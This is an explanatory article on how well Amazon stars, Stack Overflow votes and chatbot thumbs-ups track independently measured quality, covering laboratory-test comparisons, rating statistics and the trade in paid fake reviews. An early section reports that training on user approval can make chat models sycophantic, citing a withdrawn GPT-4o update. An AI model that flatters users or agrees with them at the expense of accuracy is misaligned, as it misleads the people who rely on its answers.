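# How well consumer ratings and community votes track independently measured quality

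## Ratings, votes and independent measures of quality

A consumer rating is a score that a buyer or user gives a product, service or piece of content, usually from one to five stars. A community vote is a member's vote for or against a post on a forum or question-and-answer site. Both record approval. Shoppers and companies treat the combined ratings or votes as a proxy for quality, which is much harder to observe.

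Researchers can check how well ratings reflect quality only where the same items also have an independent quality measure, meaning an assessment made without using the ratings, such as a laboratory test of a product or a search for security holes in the code of a programming answer. Such measures exist in several markets, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The question also matters to AI developers because companies train models on ratings, including the thumbs-up that users give a chatbot's reply.

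### What a star, a vote or a thumbs-up records

On Amazon a customer picks one to five stars and may add text, photos or video. That single number covers the product, the price and often the delivery. Until 2015 the rating displayed next to a product was a plain average of the stars. GeekWire's *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings* reported that the company then brought in a machine-learned model that favours newer, more helpful and verified reviews. Amazon still gives more weight to recent reviews, reasoning that products improve or decline, and to reviews from people who bought the item on the site. A star rating from someone who did not buy it there counts only once the customer adds text, an image or a video, according to a help page that SEAmod, a moderator on Amazon's seller forum, quotes. A researcher who copies the displayed rating is therefore studying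 something slightly different from one who averages the individual stars.

Ratings are voluntary, and the people who leave them are not representative of all buyers. People mostly buy products they expect to like, and buyers with mild opinions tend not to rate them. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that most were at the positive end, few in the middle and some at the negative end. An important cause was that people with extreme opinions review more often, which made the reviews less informative.

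Votes on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, come from a narrower group, because only users who have earned enough reputation points through their contributions may vote. Stack Overflow describes an upvote as a signal that a post is interesting, well-researched and useful, and also recommends upvoting to thank the author. Its description of upvotes does not explicitly mention correctness, though a downvote can signal wrong information. The displayed score is upvotes minus downvotes rather than an average, so an old answer on a busy page has had longer to collect votes than a better one posted last week.

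According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the checkmark on an accepted answer means only that the answer worked for one person, the asker. Some askers never return to accept an answer, and others don't move the checkmark when a better answer arrives.

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point. Daily users were more likely to have done so. Only 29% had ever written a comment to go with a rating. The survey recruited people who give feedback, and they warn that its results don't represent any wider group. Reactions to individual messages are very rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant receive a "love" reaction, a heart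 that the user can attach to a reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chat models on live traffic, describes users who don't give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but give one to the final concrete answer or while saying goodbye. A thumbs-up on one reply may therefore reflect the user's opinion of the whole conversation, or just politeness.

These thumbs ratings go to the developer, and other users never see them. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on the entire conversation around a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may also train on it.

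Feedback can enter training through a reward signal, a number that the model learns to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually combine several signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Because users haven't seen the new responses, the developer first trains a reward model on past reactions to predict how users would react. Han and colleagues built one from the hearts and trained an assistant on its predictions, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. *CharacterFlywheel* uses predicted approval more cautiously, to help rank candidate responses rather than as a direct reward. Both methods push the model towards whatever users approve of. Where approval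 and quality differ, the result can be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI believes that thumbs data probably added to sycophancy in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

### Quality, taste and what a buyer can find out

If two child car seats cost the same and one protects the child better in a crash, almost every parent wants the safer one. Economists call this a vertical difference, meaning that buyers agree on which product is better. People disagree about whether a novel should be sad or a wine sweet. When ratings and an outside measure differ on a matter of taste, it may mean only that people want different things, and the average rating depends heavily on who votes. For this reason, *Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared user ratings with test scores from the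 magazine *Consumer Reports* only in vertically differentiated categories.

Whether buyers agree on what is better is one matter, and whether they can tell which product has it is another. Economists sort goods by the second:

- A search good is one that the buyer can judge before paying. Printer paper is an example: the size and weight are on the packet.
- An experience good is one whose quality the buyer learns by using it, such as a bottle of wine.
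- A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even afterwards. Much medical advice belongs here, because a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway.

These categories lie on a continuum, and one product can have attributes in all of them. A parent can see the colour of a car seat in the shop and finds out within a week whether the buckle jams, but almost no reviewer will ever learn how the seat behaves in a crash. Honest ratings of a car seat can therefore contain almost no information about crash safety, the attribute parents care about most. Ratings are likely to track quality best where raters can observe it, and raters are likely to rely on price, brand or manner where they cannot.

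### Measures that do not use the ratings

Researchers have used quite different yardsticks, depending on the market.

| Independent measure | What it assesses | One weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Performance under controlled conditions | Testers choose how much each attribute counts, and buyers may weigh them differently |
| Resale price | How much of its value a used product keeps | Brand prestige also holds prices up |
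| Security review of code | Whether the code in an answer has known holes | It covers a single property; secure code can still fail to do the job |
| Sensor data | Behaviour that a device logs, such as how hard a driver brakes | It misses whatever the device cannot register |
| Expert judgement | Critics' scores for wine, films or books | Experts have tastes too, and disagree with one another |
| Examination results | What students learned from a course | Strong students do well even under weak teachers |
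| Health outcomes | Deaths, complications or recovery after treatment | A hospital that takes sicker patients looks worse unless analysts adjust for it |

Resale price may seem out of place among these measures of quality. In a news release from CU Boulder (2016), where the study's three researchers worked, De Langhe argued that reliable, well-performing products keep more of their value, so ratings that reflect quality should rise and fall with second-hand prices. The argument is sensible, but second-hand buyers can also see the ratings, so resale prices may not be wholly independent of them.

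Every measure in the table is itself a proxy. When one of them disagrees with the ratings, the fault can lie on either side.

### Measuring agreement

The usual statistic is the correlation coefficient, r. Both sets of scores are first converted to standard units, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The correlation is then the average product of each item's two scores. It ranges from −1 (the measures move in exactly opposite directions) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, object that an average of products is not something people can see or feel, and they prefer to convert it into a probability.

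The probability that suits ratings is the agreement rate. Draw two items at random; the agreement rate is the chance that the one with the higher rating is also better on the independent measure. A coin would manage 50%. If the two sets of scores jointly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, the rate depends on r alone. East Carolina University's *CL*, a statistics handout, gives an equivalent of this formula, taken from a 1994 article by Dunlap:

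agreement rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula can be derived geometrically. For each pair of items, the gap on each measure is expressed in standard units, and the measures agree when both gaps have the same sign. The quality gap can be split into a part that follows the rating gap and an unrelated remainder. Plotting the rating gap against that remainder gives a round cloud of points, so the probability of landing in any wedge from the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 2π. The pairs on which the measures agree fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Adding the two angles and dividing by 2π gives the formula.

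For r = 0.18, the arcsine is 0.181 radians. Dividing by π gives 0.058, and adding that to 0.5 gives an agreement rate of about 56%. For r = 0.40, the arcsine is 0.412, which adds 0.131 and brings the rate to 63%. Liu and colleagues illustrate the second value with Karl Pearson's 1896 figures on the heights of fathers and sons, where a correlation of 0.40 means that the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time. East Carolina University's table gives a rate of 67% for a correlation of 0.50 and 80% for a correlation of 0.80.

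Average star ratings cluster near the top of the scale and so seldom follow a bell curve, which makes an agreement rate computed from r approximate. Some studies avoid this by reporting Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the agreement rate is (1 + tau)/2 for any distribution of scores. Ties are common when a site rounds its averages, and an analyst then has to drop the tied pairs or count each as half an agreement.

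*Imperfect Progress*, a commentary on the study by de Langhe and colleagues, points out that shoppers combine ratings with other sources as they see fit. The agreement rate applies to someone who goes by the ratings alone, so a low rate does not make ratings useless.

### Noise and narrow ranges

Suppose that approval, measured without error, would correlate with quality at 0.60. A study will almost always find less than that, because both measurements contain chance error. Five buyers of a toaster are not the same as the next five, and a laboratory may test an unusually good unit. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between the items; equivalently, it is the correlation one would get between two independent rounds of the same measurement. Chance error widens the spread of the scores without making the two sets move together any more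 closely, so it pulls the correlation towards zero:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the quality measure)

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the laboratory test has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.60 is multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, 0.63, giving an observed correlation of 0.38. The agreement rate falls from about 70% to 62%.

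Noise in the ratings makes them less useful to shoppers, who have just the noisy average to go by, whereas noise in the laboratory test only makes the ratings look less accurate than they are.

Averaging more ratings reduces random error. If a single person's stars have a reliability of 0.10, the average of ten people's has a reliability of 0.53 and the average of a hundred people's has 0.92, provided that their errors are independent. De Langhe and colleagues found that product averages often rest on too few ratings. More ratings don't remove errors that raters share, however. If only people with strong feelings leave reviews, even ten thousand reviews will leave out everyone else. More ratings also don't correct rating inflation, in which scores rise over time without a matching rise in raters' satisfaction or in quality. Inflation can put a mediocre recent item above a good old one. If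 critics and customers both defer to a famous wine label, this shared error will make their scores agree more closely than their separate judgements of the wine would warrant.

Correlations also shrink when the items are all of similar quality, even if every measurement is exact. Say that safety rules keep the worst car seats off the market, and that the spread of quality among the remaining seats is half what it would otherwise be. Everything else that moves the ratings, such as colour, price and delivery, varies as much as before and now makes up a larger part of the differences between seats. If u is the fraction of the original spread that remains, the new correlation is

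ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.60 and u = 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.35, an agreement rate of 61%. The drop occurs because the seats are closer together in quality, not because the raters have become less accurate, and choosing the worse of two seats now makes less difference to the buyer. For the same reason, a correlation measured in a shop that stocks only decent products is a poor guide to a marketplace where anyone can sell.

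## Amazon stars and laboratory product tests

The marketing researcher Bart de Langhe became interested in this question after buying a car seat for his newborn son. The shop had a $300 seat from a well-known brand, which the salesperson recommended, and a $50 seat from a brand he didn't know. Online reviews of the $300 seat were mostly good, so he bought it. Later he checked *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that buys and tests products. According to TED's *Use online reviews to decide what to buy?* (2019), the $300 seat had scored significantly lower than the $50 one on crash protection and ease of use.

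A single car seat could be an exception. To find out how common such cases are, de Langhe and colleagues compared Amazon ratings with *Consumer Reports* scores for 1,272 products in 120 categories.

### How often the stars and the tests agreed

The categories included bike helmets, smoke alarms, sunscreen and blood pressure monitors, which people mostly buy for practical use. The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews and ratings* reports that the 1,272 Amazon averages were based on 344,157 ratings. The researchers also collected prices, measures of brand image, and second-hand prices from two sources.

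The product with the higher average rating also had the better test result 57% of the time, seven percentage points above chance, according to CU Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). The formula relating agreement rate to correlation gives a correlation of roughly 0.22, which means differences in stars account for about 5% of the variation in test scores.

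Even when two products' average ratings were more than a full star apart, the higher-rated one had the better test score only about 65% of the time, The Conversation reports. A full star is a big difference on Amazon, where averages cluster near the top of the scale. Part of the explanation may be that averages based on few ratings vary widely, so the widest gaps will often involve products that few people have rated.

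On a business blog, Low (2016) adds that the correlation was negative in around a third of the categories, meaning that products that did better in the tests tended to have fewer stars. This is weak evidence that stars are misleading for certain types of product, because the study had only ten or eleven products per category on average, and a correlation computed from so few products is very unstable. If the true correlation were 0.22 in every category, about 27% of the categories would still show a negative correlation by chance, which is not much less than a third.

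The second-hand prices provided a check that did not depend on the magazine's choice of tests. Average Amazon ratings failed to predict them. *Consumer Reports* scores did better, according to The Fiscal Times. The ratings' failure is worse than it first appears, because second-hand buyers can read them, and that should have brought resale prices closer to the ratings. But buyers can also read the magazine, which may partly explain why its scores did better.

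### Too few ratings

The 1,272 products had 344,157 ratings in total, an average of about 270 each, but many could have had far fewer.

The number of ratings needed to rank two products correctly depends on how far apart they are. Suppose that one kettle would average 4.3 stars if every buyer rated it, another would average 4.1, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars. With 25 ratings each, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is 1.2 × √(2/25), or 0.34 stars, which is larger than the true gap of 0.2. The lower-rated kettle would show the higher average about 28% of the time. With 500 ratings each, the standard error drops to 0.08, and the kettles would almost never appear in the wrong order.

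As expected, the Amazon averages followed the test scores more closely when more people had rated the product. But noise is unlikely to fully explain the low correlation. With the reliabilities from the earlier example, 0.5 for the ratings and 0.8 for the laboratory, an observed correlation of 0.22 would imply a noise-free correlation of 0.35, or an agreement rate of 61%. Those reliabilities are illustrative, and the real ones may be lower. However, for the stars to have a noise-free correlation of 0.80 with tested quality, the averages would need a reliability of about 0.09. The earlier example assumed roughly that reliability for one person's rating, and these averages usually pool many more people.

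### Price, brand and what shoppers believed

Among products with the same test score, those that were more expensive or from premium brands tended to have more stars. De Langhe and colleagues think that price and reputation influence reviewers' judgement. That is plausible for qualities such as crash safety, which buyers have almost no chance to observe.

The other possibility is that expensive products are better in ways the magazine doesn't score. Buyers may care how headphones look, for instance, and The Conversation lists aesthetics, popularity and emotional benefits among the things that user reviews may cover and *Consumer Reports* may not. Holding the test score constant controls only for the quality that the testers measured. Unmeasured qualities could still raise both the price and the star ratings, so the price effect alone does not prove that raters were biased.

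*The Fiscal Times* reported that price was a better guide to the *Consumer Reports* scores than the stars were, though evidently not for de Langhe's car seat.

De Langhe and colleagues also found that people judging products from the information on the page gave the average rating much more weight than the price or the number of ratings. They did not trust an average less when it came from too few ratings. More than 70% of participants said they used ratings and reviews to judge a product's durability, reliability, safety and performance, The Fiscal Times reports. De Langhe and colleagues call this trust in average ratings an "illusion of validity", meaning that people have more confidence in a cue than its accuracy justifies.

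In an earlier presentation of the project, based on 1,280 products, de Langhe and colleagues described a more specific mistake. Consumers believed that ratings reflect value for money, or quality minus price. Someone who believes this will infer that an expensive product with 4.5 stars is better than a cheap one with the same rating, because it must be good enough to justify its price. But in the Amazon data, expensive products got more stars than cheap ones of equal tested quality, so the shopper should infer that the expensive product is slightly worse.

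### Three objections

The *Journal of Consumer Research* published three commentaries in the same issue as the study. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) replied to all of them in *Star wars*.

In his commentary, *Imperfect Progress*, Simonson asked whether test scores are what buyers want, noting that only a small minority of shoppers use *Consumer Reports*. He thinks that user reviews often greatly improve people's ability to estimate quality, and that De Langhe and colleagues overstated their conclusions. They took him to be asking whether objective performance matters, and answered that it does. The survey figure supports them, since most participants hoped to learn about safety, reliability and performance from the ratings. The small readership of *Consumer Reports* doesn't show that few people care whether a product such as a smoke alarm works.

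Simonson makes a stronger point when he notes that shoppers don't have to rely on stars alone. Comparing stars with test scores can't show how good their purchases were, or how much worse they would have been without ratings.

*Beyond the Stars* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses two kinds of market. When all consumers rank the products the same way, ratings make them better off by steering them to the better product and discouraging them from buying when quality is low. When consumers differ in which product they prefer, the average rating steers everyone towards one product, and consumers may be better or worse off. The 2016 study was limited to categories of the first kind, where even a weakly informative average can do some good, though it does less if people trust it so much that they stop looking at other information.

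Winer and Fader, who come from the mathematical modeling branch of marketing, found the results neither insightful nor important. De Langhe and colleagues replied that the two had fundamentally misunderstood the study's goals. De Langhe's team had claimed that consumers trust average ratings much more than they should, which depends on how much shoppers rely on ratings as well as on the low correlation between ratings and test scores. Specialists may well have expected that low correlation, but ordinary shoppers clearly did not, or they would have relied on the ratings less.

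It is harder to tell whether a low correlation matters, because neither a correlation nor an agreement rate measures how much a buyer loses by picking the worse product. An agreement rate counts picking the second-best smoke alarm and picking the worse of the two car seats as one wrong pair each. The first mistake matters very little if every alarm on sale works, but the second could be serious.

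*Amazonian forests and trees* (Kozinets, 2016) discusses multiplicity and objectivity in research on ratings. Kozinets, a qualitative researcher who studies online communities much as an ethnographer would, pointed out that the study covered only a narrow range of consumer experience, and de Langhe and colleagues agreed.

Laboratory measurements are more objective than the final scores, because testers choose how much each attribute counts. Two laboratories could get identical readings for the suction and noise of some vacuum cleaners and still rank the machines differently. The low agreement between Amazon ratings and test scores could therefore partly reflect how one American magazine weights the attributes, which a comparison with another tester could check.

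### The same comparison in Germany

*Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) compared average customer ratings on Amazon with test results from Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer-testing organisation. It started with results for 2,473 electronic products tested between 2014 and 2017, and could match 1,322 of them, including televisions, smartphones and vacuum cleaners, with Amazon ratings across 224 categories. The correlation was poor, as it had been with a different tester in a different country.

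*Should We Trust the Stars?*, from TU Dortmund University, reports that the test winner also had the best average rating in only 69 of the 224 categories, or 31%. Categories averaged about six products, and if each had exactly six, a shopper picking at random would find the test winner in about 37 of them. Uneven category sizes raise that number, because a random pick has a one-in-two chance in a category of two. The ratings therefore probably did better than chance, though by less than the gap between 37 and 69 suggests. The measure is also strict, since a top-rated product that came a close second in the test counts as a miss. The German result looks similar to the American one, with the stars carrying some information about tested quality, but not much.

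Köcher and Köcher also found that the longer a product had been on sale, the weaker the relation between its rating and its test score. For older products, they could not demonstrate any correlation. Small samples don't easily explain this pattern, because older products have had more time to collect ratings, so their averages should be less noisy and track quality better.

One possible explanation is that customers and testers stop comparing the product with the same alternatives. A phone keeps the high ratings its buyers gave it in 2014, while a tester in 2016 compares it with newer phones. Late buyers may also differ from early ones. There is little direct evidence here for either explanation. If the first is right, giving recent reviews more weight, as Amazon does, should help somewhat.

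They also examined sales. The higher a product's average rating, the less its tested quality influenced what people bought. Sören Köcher interpreted this to mean that high ratings hide a product's actual quality from buyers to some extent. The result extends the American findings to actual purchases, because de Langhe and colleagues had measured only intentions to buy. It fits the idea that shoppers stop looking further once they see a high enough average. It is weaker evidence that the stars themselves reduced the influence of quality, since highly rated products may differ in other ways that affect sales, such as how heavily their makers advertise them.

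### Price and expectations

Newer work bears on the puzzle about price left by the 2016 study. CU Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (2025) describes six studies by Ying Zeng, Thomas Hsee and Christopher Hsee. One group of people rated products they had used, such as power banks, home theatre projectors and maps, and a second group judged the products from those ratings. The studies did not compare stars with laboratory scores, as the 2016 study had. The raters were harsher on products with higher prices. The second group didn't allow for this, so they underestimated the expensive products unless they consciously considered how price had affected the ratings.

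This finding and the Amazon data, in which expensive products had more stars than their test scores warranted, can both be true. On Amazon, an expensive product tends to differ from a cheap one in brand, looks and materials, and these may raise its rating more than the high price lowers it. Changing the price of the same product or service comes closer to isolating the effect of price. Meister and Reinholtz (2022), in *User-Generated Star Ratings Are Not Inherently Comparable*, cite Luca and Reshef, who found that when restaurants raised their prices by 3% to 9%, their ratings on the review site Yelp fell.

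The two research groups also disagree about what consumers think ratings measure. De Langhe and colleagues found that consumers think ratings reflect quality minus price, while Zeng found that they assume raters ignore price and judge quality alone. Perhaps people, when asked, say that ratings take price into account, but forget this when they shop.

Paying more for the same thing can lead someone to rate it lower, perhaps because they feel they got a worse deal or because the price led them to expect something better. *Why Do Product Prices Affect Review Ratings?*, a study of hotel reviews on a Japanese booking site, favours the second explanation. Price affected ratings more when guests were less certain of a hotel's quality, which is when they would have to rely on the price to guess what the hotel would be like. Getting a bargain was not, by itself, a primary reason for a higher rating.

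Some simple algebra shows how much damage expectations could do. Suppose that a buyer's rating depends only on the difference between the quality they got and the quality they expected. Suppose also that quality and expectations vary equally across products, and that the correlation between them is c. The correlation between ratings and quality is then

√((1 − c)/2)

If buyers cannot tell in advance which products are good, c is 0 and the correlation is 0.71. If c is 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.50. The better buyers are at guessing quality beforehand, the less closely their ratings track it, because a good product only meets their high expectations. Expectations alone would lower the correlation to the 0.22 seen on Amazon only if c were 0.9, and shoppers probably can't guess that well. Expectations may explain part of the gap between stars and tests, but the model gives no reason to think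 they explain all of it.

In this model, the better product still gets the higher rating on average. The order reverses only when buyers expect a bigger difference between two products than there really is, such as when one is 10% better but is advertised as 20% better.

### Rated alone, used to compare

Meister and Reinholtz think the underlying problem is that people rate products one at a time but use the ratings to choose between products. They illustrate this with a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, who asked people to rate how large a number was on a ten-point scale. Some people rated 9 and others rated 221. The average rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221, though anyone who saw both would have rated 221 higher. People shown 9 probably compared it with other single digits, while those shown 221 probably thought of numbers up to 999.

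To test whether star ratings could be wrong in the same way, Meister and Reinholtz needed two products, one indisputably better than the other. They used two small jobs on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do online tasks for pay. In both jobs, the worker counted the zeros in a grid of 36 ones and zeros, ten times. The jobs differed only in the bonus for each correct answer, which a random draw determined after the counting. Workers knew the possible amounts and the odds beforehand.

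| | Better job | Worse job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance | 5¢ per answer | 5¢ per answer |
| 10% chance | 25¢ per answer | 4¢ per answer |
| Average bonus | 7¢ per answer | 4.9¢ per answer |
| Workers' average rating | 3.73 stars | 4.44 stars |

Each of the 201 workers in the analysis was randomly assigned one of two jobs and rated it without knowing that the other existed. The better job could never pay less than the worse one, and its average bonus was 43% higher. But most workers in either job got 5¢, which meant missing out on 25¢ in the better job and avoiding 4¢ in the worse one. The better job got the lower rating, as the researchers had predicted.

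New workers then chose which of the two jobs to do. Among those who saw only the pay, 4.3% chose the worse job. Among those who saw only the stars, 92.3% did, because they had no other information and followed the stars. A third group saw both the pay and the stars, and 15.1% of them chose the worse job. Adding the stars more than tripled the share who chose the worse job, even though these workers had the information they needed to choose correctly. Workers who chose the worse job earned 17% less in total.

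Meister and Reinholtz had another 100 workers do both jobs and then pick one to repeat. Eighty-two picked the better-paid one. This shows which job people wanted after trying both, but it doesn't quite show which one they enjoyed more. The worse job may still have been more pleasant, as its ratings suggested, because it spared people a disappointment. A worker can be annoyed about missing 25¢ and still want another chance at it. For a shopper deciding what to buy, knowing which option people would choose again is arguably more useful than knowing which one they enjoyed more.

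Real buyers often compare several products before choosing one, and that comparison might affect their ratings. Meister and Reinholtz checked this with the workers who had seen the pay for both jobs before choosing. Those who picked the worse job gave it 4.78 stars, while those who picked the better job gave it 3.91. A second study found a similar gap. Knowing about the alternative doesn't seem to have fixed the problem, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result. Going by the percentages, only about 30 people in the first of these studies chose the worse job after seeing the pay, and people who make such an odd choice may also rate in unusual ways.

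Written reviews didn't help much either. In the last study, 928 people said which job they would choose without doing it, and the descriptions included some irrelevant details. Of those who saw stars and written reviews, 73.0% chose the worse job, compared with 68.9% of those who saw stars without reviews, a difference that could easily be chance. These averages combine opposite effects. Reviews helped a little when people otherwise had only the stars, though most still chose badly, but they made choices worse when people could also see the pay. Meister and Reinholtz point out that a reviewer who isn't thinking about the alternatives has little reason to mention them.

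### From counting zeros to shopping

Counting zeros for pennies is very different from buying a kettle, but the experiment could rule out explanations that remain possible on Amazon. Nobody can be sure why an Amazon product with a poor test score has 4.6 stars. The seller may have paid for reviews, or buyers may care about something that the laboratory didn't test. In the experiment, the researchers knew which job was better because they had set the pay themselves. They assigned the first raters at random, and there were no fake reviews. They could therefore show that expectations alone are enough to give the worse product more stars, and that many people will follow the stars even when they have better information.

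The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in a shop, because the researchers chose the bonuses to produce as much disappointment as possible. Few products offer a prize worth five times what nine out of ten buyers will get. Meister and Reinholtz acknowledge that they built the task as a strong demonstration, but they also suggest, without support from the experiment, that online marketplaces may be full of products with higher ratings and lower quality than others at the same price. The Amazon data offer a rough check. If expectations usually put products in the wrong order, the agreement rate would be below 50%, but it was 57%.

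Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this mechanism. In *Consumers Believe Star Ratings are Comparable Even When They are Not*, Meister and Reinholtz (2023) also analysed more than 400,000 observations from the home-rental site Airbnb and found that ratings were lower where expectations were higher. They expect the distortion to be greatest for products at the edge of a price tier, such as the cheapest luxury car or the most expensive budget hotel. Guests may be very pleased with that budget hotel and give it 4.7 stars, but this doesn't prove that it is better than a luxury hotel with 4.4 stars, because few of them were comparing the two.

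## Paid reviews on Amazon

Some Amazon sellers pay reviewers to give five stars. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2020) studied this trade directly in *The Market for Fake Reviews*. They collected data from the private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers, then followed the products on Amazon. *Marketing Science* published the study in 2022. *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the final version, describes how the trade works.

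### Five stars for a refund

Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". On an average day between March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 groups, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. Some people belonged to several groups, so adding up the membership counts overstates the size of the market. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but they soon reappeared.

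A seller posts a photo of a product with a phrase such as "need reviews", and interested members reply by private message. The seller gives them keywords to search for on Amazon rather than a link, because Amazon might notice where the visitors came from. They find the product, pay the full price and post a five-star review, and the seller then refunds them through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a cash commission, which averaged $6.24. In an earlier draft, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) add that sellers typically asked reviewers to wait ten days before posting, though some reviewers were too anxious for their refund to wait.

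Sellers wanted reviewers who lived in the United States and had written reviews before, and encouraged them to write long reviews and add photos or video. Because the reviewer actually buys the product, Amazon labels the review a verified purchase, which gives it extra weight in the displayed rating.

The main cost to the seller is the product itself. With no commission, one fake review costs

production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission)

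He and colleagues calculate the cost of a fake review using a sales tax of 6.56%, a PayPal fee of 2.9% and, for some categories, an Amazon commission of 8%. For a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, a fake review costs the seller about $19.40. Each ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. At the same selling price, fake reviews are therefore a better deal for the product that is cheaper to make, which may well be the worse one. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment and any difference in how many extra sales a fake review brings to each product.

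### During and after a campaign

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked posts from the groups roughly at random and found about 1,500 of the advertised products on Amazon. The researchers treated the first and last Facebook posts they could find for a product as the start and end of its campaign. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, but some went on for months, and the average was 23 days.

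These products were already well rated when the campaigns began, averaging 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products that appeared in the same Amazon searches. They were newer than the competitors, with a median age of five months against fifteen, but only 94 were in their first month on the site. Almost none came from well-known brands. Some of the products may have owed their good ratings to earlier campaigns that the researchers missed.

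| | After buying starts | After buying stops |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each week's new ratings | Rises from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5, then starts to fade after two weeks | Falls from 4.4 to 4.1 within eight weeks |
| New reviews per week | Nearly double | Start to fall after one or two weeks |
| Units sold per week | Rise from about 16 to 20 | Fall |
| Position in search results | Improves | Keeps most of the improvement for at least two months |

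The fall from 4.4 to 4.1 comes from *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a short overview by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio. The sales figures are partly estimates, because Amazon does not publish unit sales.

Even a small campaign can change how a product compares with its rivals. The median product had 45 reviews when the researchers first saw reviewers being recruited for it. If those reviews averaged 4.3 stars, buying 20 five-star reviews would raise a plain average to 4.5, an increase as large as the true gap between the two kettles in the earlier example.

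### What the purge revealed about sales

The rise in sales doesn't by itself show that the fake reviews worked. Sellers often cut their prices and bought more advertising when they started recruiting reviewers. They also tended to start when sales were falling, and sales might have recovered anyway.

A change at Amazon let the researchers separate these causes. Amazon normally took a long time to delete suspicious reviews, but in mid-March 2020 it suddenly began removing a very large number quickly, so sellers who happened to be recruiting reviewers around then got little or no benefit from the reviews they paid for. He and colleagues used 78 products whose campaigns began close to the purge as a control group and the other 1,412 products as the treated group.

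The researchers then compared how sales changed in each group after recruiting began, a method called difference-in-differences. The control products were older on average and had more reviews and lower recent ratings, so the researchers matched the groups on these characteristics. This left 48 control products and 987 treated ones. The model also allowed for lasting differences between products and for events that affected every product in a given week, such as holidays.

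He and colleagues measured sales by Amazon's sales rank, on which a lower number means more sales. The control products' rank number rose by about 22%, so they were selling less. The treated products' rank number ended up about 31% lower than if it had risen by the same percentage, which made it 16% lower than before the campaign (1.22 × 0.69 = 0.84). The researchers call the 16% the overall effect, but the 31% is the better estimate of what the reviews achieved, because it includes the decline in sales they prevented. That estimate is not very precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 45%, calculated from the standard error. These are also changes in rank, and the percentage change in units sold could be quite different.

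The comparison is fair only if the control sellers ended up in that group through bad luck, not because they differed from the treated sellers. Several checks support this. Amazon's deletions during the purge were concentrated on particular reviewers rather than particular products. The number of reviews rose about 10% more for the treated products than for the control products, whose increase was too small to distinguish from chance. In the matched sample, neither group significantly changed its prices, coupons or advertising. Sales in the two groups had moved similarly until about two weeks before the first Facebook post.

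The purge coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States, when people abruptly changed what they bought. The model removes changes that affected every product equally, but with 48 control products, a few that happened to be hurt more than most could still change the result.

### Fraud or advertising

Fake reviews could in theory help shoppers find good products. He et al. discuss a 2006 model by Dellarocas in which sales rise more and more steeply as a product's rating improves. Sellers with high ratings then gain the most from raising them further, so good sellers buy the most reviews. Similarly, the maker of a good product gains more from advertising, because it can expect the first buyers to return and recommend the product. A good new product with no reviews might need a few fake ones to be noticed.

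After sellers stopped paying for reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. The increase was larger for products that had fewer than 50 reviews before the campaign, and largest for those listed for less than 60 days. Two months after the campaigns ended, more than 20% of the new ratings for these recently listed products were one star. If the products were good, honest buyers should have kept giving them high ratings. He and colleagues concluded that mostly low-quality products used fake reviews, and that these reviews deceived and harmed consumers.

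The result for the newest products, those listed for at most four months with no more than eight reviews, needs some care because 83% of them had a perfect 5.0 average shortly before the campaign. Those ratings could not rise, and would probably have fallen as more people reviewed the products, even without any cheating.

Any sales boost might bring in more one-star reviews, so the researchers trained a program to tell one-star reviews written after the campaigns from earlier ones for the same products. Depending on the settings, it was right 61% to 75% of the time, both in this test and in another that used reviews of competing products. The later reviews featured phrases like "stop work" and "waste money", while the earlier ones featured product-specific words such as "duvet" or "milk frother". This fits the idea that buyers felt cheated. Products breaking after months of use could explain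 some of the difference, but would not easily explain the similar result for competing products, which had usually been on sale for longer.

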